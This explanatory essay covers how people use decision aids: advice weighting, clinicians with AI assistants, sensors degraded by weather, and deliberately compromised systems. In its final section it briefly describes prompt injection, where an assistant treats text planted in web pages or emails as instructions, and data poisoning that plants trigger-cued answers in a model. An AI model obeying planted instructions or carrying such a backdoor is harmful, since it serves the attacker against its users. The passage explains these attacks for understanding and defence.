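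Lehner and colleagues then let the user partly distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, accepting 70% of the former and 30% of the latter. Accuracy rises to 66%. They describe this as more than making up for the drawbacks of weighing and rejecting advice. It is better than the user's unaided 60%, but still below the 70% the user would get by accepting everything. If the user accepted correct advice at the same rate as they rejected wrong advice, that rate would have to be about 78% to match the aid.

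Users can also do well by judging when they need help. In another version of the example, the user first judges whether they can solve the problem unaided, and this judgement is right 70% of the time. If they expect to succeed, they ignore the aid; otherwise, they accept its advice. Accuracy is then 74%, higher than that of the aid or the user alone. This calculation assumes that the initial judgement takes no time and that the aid is no more likely to fail on problems the user would get wrong.

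The second assumption matters more than Lehner and colleagues allowed. They considered an aid that solves every problem the user could solve and some others, and reported that the overlap had a small effect. But their comparison also raised the user's accuracy after rejecting advice from 40% to 60%. If that accuracy is 60% in both versions, the overlap lowers the combined result from 74% to 67%, because a user who rejects wrong advice has no right answer to replace it with. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a related problem, in which a person imperfectly combines private information with an AI's recommendation. One mistake it studies is correlation neglect, or treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent.

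The ambulance controller is in a better position than Lehner's user because the radio supplies information that the aid doesn't have. The controller can therefore be right when the aid is likely to be wrong. Lehner and colleagues similarly suggested that building aids to imitate human experts may be misguided.

### Pilots and a forecast that might be wrong

These calculations assume that people apply what they know. Layton, Smith and McCoy tested this assumption in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994) with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot had to reroute four flights around bad weather, using a map of the United States that showed current and forecast storms. Ten pilots drew their own routes, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest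 route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools and saw a suggested route as soon as each case began.

The program had a known weakness in that it treated forecasts as certain. The third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms, was designed to expose this. By default, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. The forecast map showed a gap there, but summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile and the gap might have closed. A western route was safer, and the program found one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and rain.

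One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the risky eastern one, as did three of the ten who could ask for a suggestion and four of the ten who received one automatically. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes this as four times as many pilots accepting a poor plan. That ratio is correct, but with ten pilots per group, a gap at least as large as one against four would occur about 30% of the time even if the designs made no difference.

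The first case gives firmer evidence of an effect, although the computer's suggestion, a northern route fairly close to a storm, was reasonable. Eighteen of the 20 pilots who could get suggestions chose that route, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. Six of those ten kept farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to what the pilots had to look at. Those who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the point where it turned south, where they saw how close the next leg came to the storm. Most of the others checked the suggestion on the national map and concluded it looked fine. The researchers had not predicted this result and admitted that they too had not thought through the forecast's uncertainty in that case.

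They also rejected "overreliance" as an explanation, with good reason. In the Cheyenne case, nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out detailed routes in more than one direction. Several drew the western route, saw moderate turbulence along its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the computer's route without examining its weakness. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Every pilot presumably knew the missing context, that forecasts can be wrong, but the suggestion didn't prompt them to use it.

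Removing the suggestions would have led some pilots to choose less efficient routes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. In the Cheyenne case, one pilot without suggestions flew all the way around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required.

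Smith et al. combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers who used the same three designs. They concluded that showing people a recommendation early in their own evaluation can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. According to Hayes and colleagues, the harm seemed smaller when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's solution.

### Using a fact that the algorithm lacks

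The pilots had general knowledge about forecasts. A person may instead have a specific fact about the case, such as the ambulance controller's road closure, and then has to decide how far to depart from the aid. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to do this badly in a particular way, which they call naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they know something useful:

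final prediction = w × own prediction + (1 − w) × algorithm's prediction

Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 ice creams a day. The shop's manager knows that a festival next door will add 40, and predicts 150. Averaging the two predictions gives 125, which is 15 below the actual sales of 140. The next day there is no festival and the algorithm's 100 is right, but the manager guesses 120, so the average is 110. Equal weighting gives the manager's prediction too little influence when the manager knows about the festival and too much when the manager is only guessing.

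Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people online to predict demand for 20 products using an algorithm's predictions. Participants' habit of averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them, cut the error by 25%. This presumably helped them see which of their own facts the algorithm left out. In a third experiment, encouraging participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm's predictions only based on their private information cut the error by 34%.

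*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* similarly proposes that organisations ask staff how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for their own forecast. The ice-cream manager would answer "40 more" on the first day and "nothing" on the second. The paper proves, in simplified models, that this question leads to more accurate predictions because human judgement contains random error. The manager's error-prone estimate of ordinary demand no longer affects the prediction.

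Some evidence suggests that professionals can recognise wrong advice in real work. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers at a child maltreatment hotline, who used an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The workers' decisions changed after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. Because of a technical fault, the tool sometimes displayed an incorrect score. The workers were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

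A hotline worker who has heard the caller's allegations can notice that a score doesn't fit. Independent information like this makes overriding worthwhile. But the scores in the study were wrong because of a fault in the tool, not because its designers had left out a variable, so the study shows only that people can sometimes detect a bad score. A missing variable might be harder to notice, since the score would look the same as in every similar case.

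An alternative is to assign cases to the aid or to people according to the aid's confidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) studied people who used AI predictions to check facts. They gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own evidence. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would also see the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

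This policy depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. An aid that receives no information about road closures would be as confident about a blocked road as about an open one, so the policy would automate the cases that need a controller.

### Clinicians advised by AI

Doctors now face the same problem with language models, which can consider only the facts about a patient that someone has given them. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the main randomised trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the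 first or second opinion, but doctors and AI together were again not clearly better than AI alone.

Trials based on written cases are weak evidence that doctors add nothing, because they usually give the doctor and the model the same text. This removes the doctor's main advantage, since the doctor has not examined the patient or noticed anything that the text leaves out. Such trials measure how well doctors judge a model's reasoning, but provide little evidence about the value of what doctors know and the model doesn't.

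Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how doctors respond to wrong advice. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and sources. They also rated whether each source supported the answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct.

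The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer in 110 of 171 cases and rejected correct help in the other 61. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 31 of 48 cases and gave it up for bad advice in the other 17. Disuse was therefore again more common than misuse. Following CORA every time would probably have worked better, because it was right on about 168 of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues report its accuracy.

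Citations made a large difference to which advice the physicians accepted:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations, since CORA was right 93% of the time when most raters saw support in at least one source and 66% of the time when they did not. But in 15 of the 17 cases where physicians gave up a right answer for bad advice, they thought a citation supported CORA. A genuine source can support an answer in general and still not apply to a particular patient.

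The study can't show that the citations caused physicians to change their minds. It didn't assign supportive citations at random, and a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. The wrong answers with apparent support may also have been more plausible to begin with. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model far behind today's best, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current systems.

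Explanations do not reliably protect doctors either. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors.

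A trial in lung pathology had a more reassuring result. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue samples with and without PulmoFoundation, an image-analysis model. The model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations, and only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI prediction. If all 120 wrong predictions could have misled someone, those 12 cases amount to one in ten, compared with 17 out of 48 for CORA.

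The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some of the pathologists who saw a wrong prediction may have been wrong already and so could not have switched from a right answer. Differences between the tasks could also explain part of the gap. The pathologists could check the model against the tissue in front of them, whereas the dermatologists had only a written question and had to judge CORA largely by its sources.

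## Sensors that lose precision

An algorithm that accounts for every relevant fact will still give wrong advice if its measurements are poor. Repeated measurements of the same thing may scatter (noise) or all be wrong in the same direction (bias), or the sensor may stop measuring (loss of signal).

Noise makes repeated measurements of the same thing differ, as when someone steps on the bathroom scales three times and reads 70.4, 69.7 and 70.2 kilograms. On a controller's radar screen, it can make an aircraft that is flying straight seem to zigzag, because each position fix has its own small error. A bias is an error that stays the same from one reading to the next, like that of a clock that is always five minutes fast. An altimeter has a bias when the pilot has set it to the wrong sea-level pressure. If the setting is 10 hectopascals too high, the altimeter shows almost 300 feet too much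 every time the pilot checks it.

A camera loses its signal when low sun shines straight into the lens, because the affected pixels all reach their maximum value and a lorry looks the same as the sky behind it. Signal loss isn't always obvious, because a dead sensor may keep sending its last value or a zero, and the algorithm may treat either as a measurement.

If the errors in noisy readings are independent, the average of n readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one reading, so averaging four readings halves the noise. But four readings take four times as long to collect, and errors in fog may not be independent, since the same fog bank affects one reading after another. Correcting bias requires comparison with a trustworthy reference, and lost signal requires a different sensor. Strictly, only noise is a loss of precision, but bad weather often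 causes bias and lost signal too. For example, rain on a lens may first blur the picture and then hide part of it.

### What weather and wear do to sensors

A camera records the light that reaches it. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and radar does the same with radio waves. Pressure sensors measure how hard the air pushes, which aircraft use to work out their speed and altitude. The same weather affects these sensors very differently:

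| | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Airspeed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Echoes weaken, and droplets return false ones | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops blur or hide the view | Weaker and false echoes | Weaker echoes and clutter | Water may enter the tube |
| Low sun | Pixels saturate | Some extra noise | No effect | No effect |
| Ice, snow or dirt on the sensor | Hides part of the view | Blocks some of the beams | Wet snow absorbs the signal | Blocks the tube |
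| Wear and knocks | Scratches scatter light, and a bent mount causes bias | The laser dims | A bent mount causes bias | Slow drift causes bias |

Fog scatters light, so the contrast between an object and its background shrinks exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. If the visibility is 100 metres, a car 25 metres away keeps 47% of its contrast, and one 50 metres away keeps 22%. Fog weakens a lidar signal more, because the light crosses the fog twice. An echo from 50 metres away has 5% of the strength it would have in clear air.

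Radar works in fog because a typical car radar's waves are about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets, at about a hundredth of a millimetre across, are small enough to scatter little of the signal. Raindrops are much closer in size to the wavelength and scatter more. But radar has lower resolution than a camera and can't detect painted lines or the text on road signs. A car with both sensors is more likely to have one that still works.

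An aircraft's airspeed reading is calculated from two pressures. A pitot probe, a small forward-facing tube, measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and ports on the side of the aircraft measure the pressure of the surrounding air. The speed is approximately proportional to the square root of the difference between the two. If ice blocks the mouth of the tube while its drain hole stays open, pressure leaks out and the indicated speed drops. When the measured difference falls to a quarter of its true value, the indicated speed is half what it should be. If ice also blocks the drain hole, air stays trapped in the tube, and the indicated speed rises when the aircraft climbs and falls when it descends, regardless of its real speed.

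### From noisy readings to wrong advice

Suppose an aid sounds an alarm whenever a reading exceeds 2 units. Readings average 0 when there is no hazard and 3 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The aid detects 84% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 2.3% of cases without one. Rain then doubles the standard deviation to 2. The averages and the threshold stay the same, but more readings fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The hit rate falls to 69%, the false alarm rate rises to 16%, and d′ drops from 3 to 1.5.

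The table shows what this does to 10,000 cases of which 1% involve a hazard, and compares noise with other faults in the same sensor:

| State of the sensor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84% | 2.3% | 84 | 225 | 27% |
| Noise doubled | 69% | 16% | 69 | 1,571 | 4% |
| Every reading 1 unit too high | 98% | 16% | 98 | 1,571 | 6% |
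| Every reading 1 unit too low | 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 13 | 79% |
| Stuck at zero | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | No alarms |

Every row uses the same algorithm. When the noise doubles, the user hears 1,640 alarms instead of 309, and about one in 24 is true instead of one in four. The aid also misses 31 hazards instead of 16, so the user has more reason to doubt it both when it sounds an alarm and when it doesn't.

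Bias leaves d′ at 3. If engineers discover that every reading is 1 unit too high, they can restore the original performance exactly by raising the threshold by 1. No threshold can restore the original performance of a noisy sensor. Raising the threshold from 2 to 4 would return false alarms to 2.3%, but hits would fall to 31%.

The sensor that reads too low may be the most misleading. It misses half of all hazards, but nearly four in five of its alarms are true, so a user who judges the aid by its alarms would trust it more than an aid with a healthy sensor.

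### Errors that grow with prediction

Many aids predict events minutes ahead, and a small error in their current data can become a large one by then. If an aid's estimate of an aircraft's speed is off by 5 knots (nautical miles per hour), the predicted position will be off by about 0.8 nautical miles after ten minutes and 1.7 after twenty. Errors in direction also grow. At 450 knots an aircraft covers 75 nautical miles in ten minutes, so an error of one degree in its track puts the predicted position 1.3 nautical miles to one side.

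These errors matter for the conflict alerts that air traffic controllers receive. American controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally unless they are separated by height. Suppose one aircraft is catching up with another on the same route, and an aid predicts that the gap will be 6 miles in ten minutes. If the errors in the two aircraft's speeds are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 knots, the error in the closing speed has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 knots. Over ten minutes this becomes 1.2 miles, so there is about a 20% chance that the gap will be less than 5 miles. If the speed errors were twice as large, the chance would be 34%.

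An alert ten minutes ahead would probably be false, but silence would be wrong one time in five. Two minutes ahead, the same 6-mile prediction would have a standard deviation of only 0.24 miles, so the aid could safely stay silent. Waiting makes the prediction more accurate but leaves the controller less time to turn an aircraft.

A radar tracker estimates speed from changes in position, which magnifies noise. Two fixes 12 seconds apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 nautical miles (about 90 metres), give a speed with a standard deviation of 21 knots. Trackers reduce this error by combining many fixes, but then they take longer to detect a turn.

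Controllers therefore have to tolerate false alerts, though prediction error isn't their only cause. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts from five American control centres and found that about 45% were false. It found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them later. These controllers were watching the traffic on radar, which probably helped them judge each alert on its merits. The result might not hold for people who can't see the data behind an alarm.

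### Air France flight 447

Early on 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The captain had left the two copilots in the cockpit at about 2:02. According to *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators BEA, the speed indications became incorrect at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilots lost control of the flight path. By the time the captain returned a minute and a half later, the aircraft had stalled. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

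An A330 has three pitot probes so that the computers can compare their readings and reject a probe that fails. This works if the probes fail separately. Here the ice probably affected them together, so the computers could detect a problem but not determine the true speed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed. It rejected the air data, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres.

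The loss of airspeed was temporary, and BEA does not treat it as a sufficient cause of the crash. In its account, inappropriate control inputs then destabilised the aircraft. The crew did not connect the missing airspeed with the procedure for it, did not recognise that they were approaching a stall, and never diagnosed the stall. Earlier A330 and A340 flights had also lost reliable airspeed at cruising altitude without crashing. The missing-airspeed procedure relies on pitch and engine thrust, neither of which depends on the pitot probes, so the crew still had good information to fly by.

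Other aids passed the bad measurements on. The flight director, whose bars show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. BEA lists its indications among the factors that may have led the crew to believe their actions were appropriate. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts, but the crew did not respond effectively. It later fell silent while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the system treated the angle of attack as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots and could not give a warning without a valid angle. When the nose came down and the speed picked up, the warning could start again, so the crew might have heard it start after a correct action and stop after a wrong one.

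Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, present the accident as an example of skills that decline when automation does most of the work. As evidence, they quote BEA's finding that the crew had no training in flying manually at high altitude. But this finding points to a skill the pilots had never been taught rather than one they had lost, and fixing that would take different training. Either way, the crew had to take over from the automation when the task was hardest. The five officers Veitch and colleagues interviewed on two partly automated Norwegian ferries face a similar arrangement. They described their role as "backup", taking control when needed.

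### Automatic braking in the rain

A driver may have only a second or two to react. In 2021, the American Automobile Association published tests of how rain affects automatic emergency braking, which stops a car if the driver does not. Its engineers sprayed water onto the windscreens of test cars, in front of the cameras, and drove the cars at a stationary vehicle. The cars hit it in 17% of runs at 25 miles per hour and 33% of runs at 35 miles per hour.

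Part of the difference comes from braking distance, which rises with the square of speed. A car at 35 miles per hour needs almost twice the distance to brake that it needs at 25, so its sensors have to recognise the obstacle from farther away. The test reproduced only the water on the glass. Rain in the air would also reduce visibility, and a wet road would lengthen the braking distance, so the cars may have done better in the test than they would in a real storm. Cars have also improved since 2021. The test is therefore better evidence that rain can matter a great deal than of how often today's cars would fail.

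### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for the car. FSD acts by itself rather than advising the driver, but it includes a decision aid, a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla developed this system when it began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021.

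The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating FSD's behaviour in poor visibility since October 2024 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start of the investigation, and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. It now emphasises a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

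In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

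Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. This may help with saturated pixels, but it can't restore contrast that fog or dust has removed. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA says it suspects, based on reports of the nine crashes, that some drivers did not realise that glare, fog or dust had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in. The agency asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver watching the road, as drivers in fog should, can easily miss a silent yellow message. NHTSA also asks whether some of Tesla's public statements are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", which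 could lead drivers to rely on the system when it has the least information about the road.

False alarms are part of the same problem. NHTSA asked Tesla for every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and for any effect on missed detections. On the day of the letter, the agency closed a separate evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. It did so because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). A higher threshold for braking would reduce such complaints but make the car slower to react to a real obstacle in fog. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla made this tradeoff and has not found that it did.

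The nine crashes show that the warning can fail in ordinary bad weather, but not how often. Measuring FSD's reliability in fog would require the number of miles people drive with it in fog, and the mileage requested in the letter is broken down by month, model and driving mode but not by weather. The crash count is probably too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying crashes consistently. But the list also leaves out every occasion on which the system gave a timely warning and the driver took over.

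Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents. By early December, the agency appears not to have announced an outcome.

### When the person can't see either

A driver who takes over in fog also has trouble seeing. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, counted 39,690 injury crashes in fog and similar weather in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Almost half of them, 18,911, also happened in the dark. The counts don't show how much fog raises the risk, because they don't account for how much people drove in these conditions, but they do show that unaided human vision is a poor fallback.

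Fog can also distort a driver's sense of speed, though researchers have disagreed about the direction. In *Speed Perception Fogs Up as Visibility Drops*, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) found that people in a simulator thought they were going more slowly when the scene was foggy, and drove faster. In *Foggy Perception Slows Us Down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) pointed out that real fog hides distant things more than near ones, whereas lowering the contrast of the whole scene affects them equally. When they simulated this difference, people overestimated their speed and drove more slowly. The second simulation is closer to what drivers see, so its result is probably the better guide. Even so, a driver who slows down may still be going too fast for the visibility.

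When the same conditions impair both a sensor and its human backup, the backup helps less than separate tests of the two would suggest. Suppose that in foggy weather a camera misses 30% of stopped cars, and so does the driver. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same car 9% of the time. But suppose the fog is thin in half the cases, where each misses 10%, and dense in the other half, where each misses 50%. Each still misses 30% on average, but both miss the same car 0.5 × 0.10² + 0.5 × 0.50² = 13% of the time, and 25% of the time in dense fog. A radar that missed 30% of cars in thin and dense fog alike would be no better than the camera on average, but the radar and the driver would both miss the same car only 9% of the time.

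Fog, unlike ice in a pitot probe, is visible to the person using the sensor. A driver who knows that cameras work badly in fog can therefore stop relying on them before any warning appears. This helps only if the driver can do better than the aid or has a safer option. In dense fog, taking the wheel at the same speed might achieve little, but slowing down gives both the driver and the camera more time. When a camera is dirty or catches glare that the driver doesn't, the driver can see well and could easily take over, but has no reason to suspect that the camera is impaired.

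A third system can instead decide who should be in control. Fuchs and colleagues built such a manager for a simulated car that either a human or an automated driver could steer. They varied the conditions so that one driver, both or neither had trouble sensing other vehicles. The manager learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties. It received penalties for collisions and for frequent changes of control, which would tire and endanger a real driver.

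The trained manager avoided collisions whenever at least one of the drivers was able to. It eliminated up to 26 avoidable collisions compared with a manager that chose at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, however, and comparison with a simple rule such as "give control to the person when the camera is dirty" would have been a harder test of whether the learning was worthwhile. The manager also received information about the conditions and what each driver could sense. In a real car, that information would have to come from sensors that the same weather might impair.

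A later version, described in *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (Fuchs, Passarella and Conti, 2024), removed some of these demands. The manager watches from outside and makes a new choice only when the car breaks a limit, for example by getting too close to another vehicle. In some tests the team scored up to 187% of what its better driver achieved alone. Fewer interventions make the system less confusing, but the car may break a distance limit only when little time is left to act.

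The human drivers in both papers were computer models, which take control instantly when the manager assigns it to them. A real driver has to notice the request, look up and work out what is happening. At 60 miles per hour a car travels about 27 metres each second, so in fog it would cover 100 metres of visible road in less than four seconds. A manager for real cars would have to predict that the camera was about to fail and hand over control while the driver still had time to act.

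## Systems that have been compromised

Fog and ice degrade a sensor regardless of which decision depends on it. A person who tampers with an aid can pick the decision. A compromised system is an aid whose inputs, model, software or display someone has deliberately altered, and the place of the alteration determines which checks can still reveal it:

| What someone has altered | Effect on the aid | A check that could reveal it |
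|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as a scan or a position signal | Working software reasons from false facts | A second source of the same facts |
| Training data or the finished model | Wrong answers in chosen cases, normal ones elsewhere | Tests that include the chosen cases |
| Software | The aid no longer does what its designers wrote | Comparison with a clean copy |
| Display | The user sees something other than the aid's conclusion | A separate display |

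False inputs can mislead an aid even when nobody has tampered with the aid itself. For example, an AI assistant that reads web pages or emails for its user may treat text planted there as an instruction, and then give advice that suits whoever planted it.

An altered model may be harder to detect. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) describes data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in the material a model learns from. The model then gives the planted answer only when a request contains a particular cue. Its overall performance does not drop, so it would score as well as a clean model on a test without the cue.

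### Random errors and chosen errors

Suppose an aid advises on 1,000 decisions, 10 of them critical, and errs on 20. If the errors fall at random, an average of 20 × 10/1,000 = 0.2 of them affect a critical decision, and there is about an 82% chance that none does. An attacker who controls the errors can make the aid err on all 10 critical decisions and scatter the other 10 errors among the rest. The aid is still 98% reliable overall, but its reliability on critical decisions falls from an average of 98% to zero.

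If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a critical one does 100, the random errors do 19.8 + 0.2 × 100, or about 40 units of harm on average. The chosen errors do 10 + 10 × 100 = 1,010 units, about 25 times as much.

An aid's record is weaker evidence of how it will perform if the aid may have been compromised. If an aid has made no errors in n cases, we can usually be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 correct answers in a row suggest an error rate below one in 1,000. This rule assumes that future cases resemble past ones. That assumption fails if an attacker is waiting for a particular case before interfering, or has only recently begun tampering with the aid.

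Ordinary sensor noise tends to show up as scattered readings and disagreement between sensors, but a false signal can be as smooth as a real one, and two sensors that both receive it will agree. Every health indicator may look normal, and if the aid's software has been altered, that software may be producing the aid's reports about its own condition. *A View from the Cockpit* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2020) points out that safety engineering in aviation deals with random failures of machines and people, not deliberate attempts to cause them.

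Errors can cluster in a few cases because an attacker chose them or because an algorithm ignores something, such as road closures. Road closures stay where they are when a controller learns to look out for them, but an attacker who sees that users double-check one kind of case can switch to another.

The example assumes an attacker who knows which decisions are critical and has access at the right moment. Many real attackers probably lack that knowledge and access, and some, such as those demanding a ransom, want the victim to notice. The calculation therefore gives the worst case for an aid with 20 errors rather than a forecast.

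### Pilots who receive false data

Smith and colleagues tested 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320, each flying alone in a simplified simulator. The pilots knew the study was about cybersecurity but not which systems would give false information or when.

In one scenario, the collision-avoidance system warned of aircraft that did not exist and issued instructions to climb or descend. Pilots must follow such instructions within seconds, and all but one did so for as long as the system issued them. After an average of four or five false instructions, 26 of the 30 pilots turned the alerts down, and 11 of these switched the system off completely. Two pilots diverted to their departure airport.

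Most pilots had recognised that the aircraft were false. Some said they normally got one such instruction a year at most, and air traffic control could not see the intruders. But they still could not tell whether the next alarm would be false. They could keep making steep climbs and descents, or do without the system and risk failing to notice a real aircraft. Twenty-eight pilots felt that the attack had made the flight less safe.

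The second scenario involved a false terrain warning just before landing. Twenty pilots abandoned their first approach, as their training required, and ten landed anyway, mostly because they could see that the warning was wrong. Of the 20 who made a second approach, 11 switched the warning system off, eight ignored it and landed, and one abandoned the approach again.

In the third scenario, the landing guidance led smoothly, with no alarm, to a point about two kilometres too far along the runway. Twenty-six pilots abandoned the approach, at an average height of 930 feet, with little more than a minute left before touchdown. Many of them noticed the error because of lights beside the runway that show whether an aircraft is at the right height. Those lights do not depend on the radio signal, but in cloud the pilots would have seen them later or not at all. Once they suspected the guidance,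 most found the problem easy to handle because they could land by another method.

All the pilots kept the aircraft under control. They were much less tolerant of false alarms than the American controllers in the previous section, who could check each alert on radar, whereas a pilot has no time to check an instruction to avoid a collision. The experiment may also have made pilots more willing to switch systems off than they would be at work. They expected some kind of attack, and they all went through the scenarios in the same order, so suspicion could carry over from one to the next.

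### False positions from satellite navigation

Pilots and ships' officers now encounter false data outside simulators too, mostly through satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from signals that are very weak by the time they reach it, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming drowns the signals out, which crews can normally see because the receiver usually indicates that it has lost its position. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver may show a wrong position as valid, as it might with a sensor bias, except that somebody else controls the error.

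The number of times aircraft lost their GPS signal rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024, according to the International Air Transport Association. This figure is better evidence about jamming than about spoofing, which may leave the signal apparently intact. In March 2025 the United Nations agencies for aviation, shipping and telecommunications jointly urged governments to protect satellite navigation from interference.

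A false GPS position can affect several aids in a cockpit. Newer terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's GPS position with a map of the ground, so a false position can trigger a warning to pull up when there is no high ground nearby. A crew cruising at 35,000 feet can safely dismiss the warning because no mountain is that high, but a crew descending at night towards an airport among hills has to take it seriously. If the same crew has already dismissed several warnings on that flight, it faces the problem that the pilots in Smith and colleagues' work had with false collision alerts.

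Ships broadcast their satellite positions to one another, so a false position from one ship can appear on the displays of others whose own receivers work perfectly. In June 2025 the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates during heavy interference with satellite navigation in the region. The Emirati energy ministry preliminarily attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement aboard one of the tankers. A false position could have contributed to that misjudgement, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

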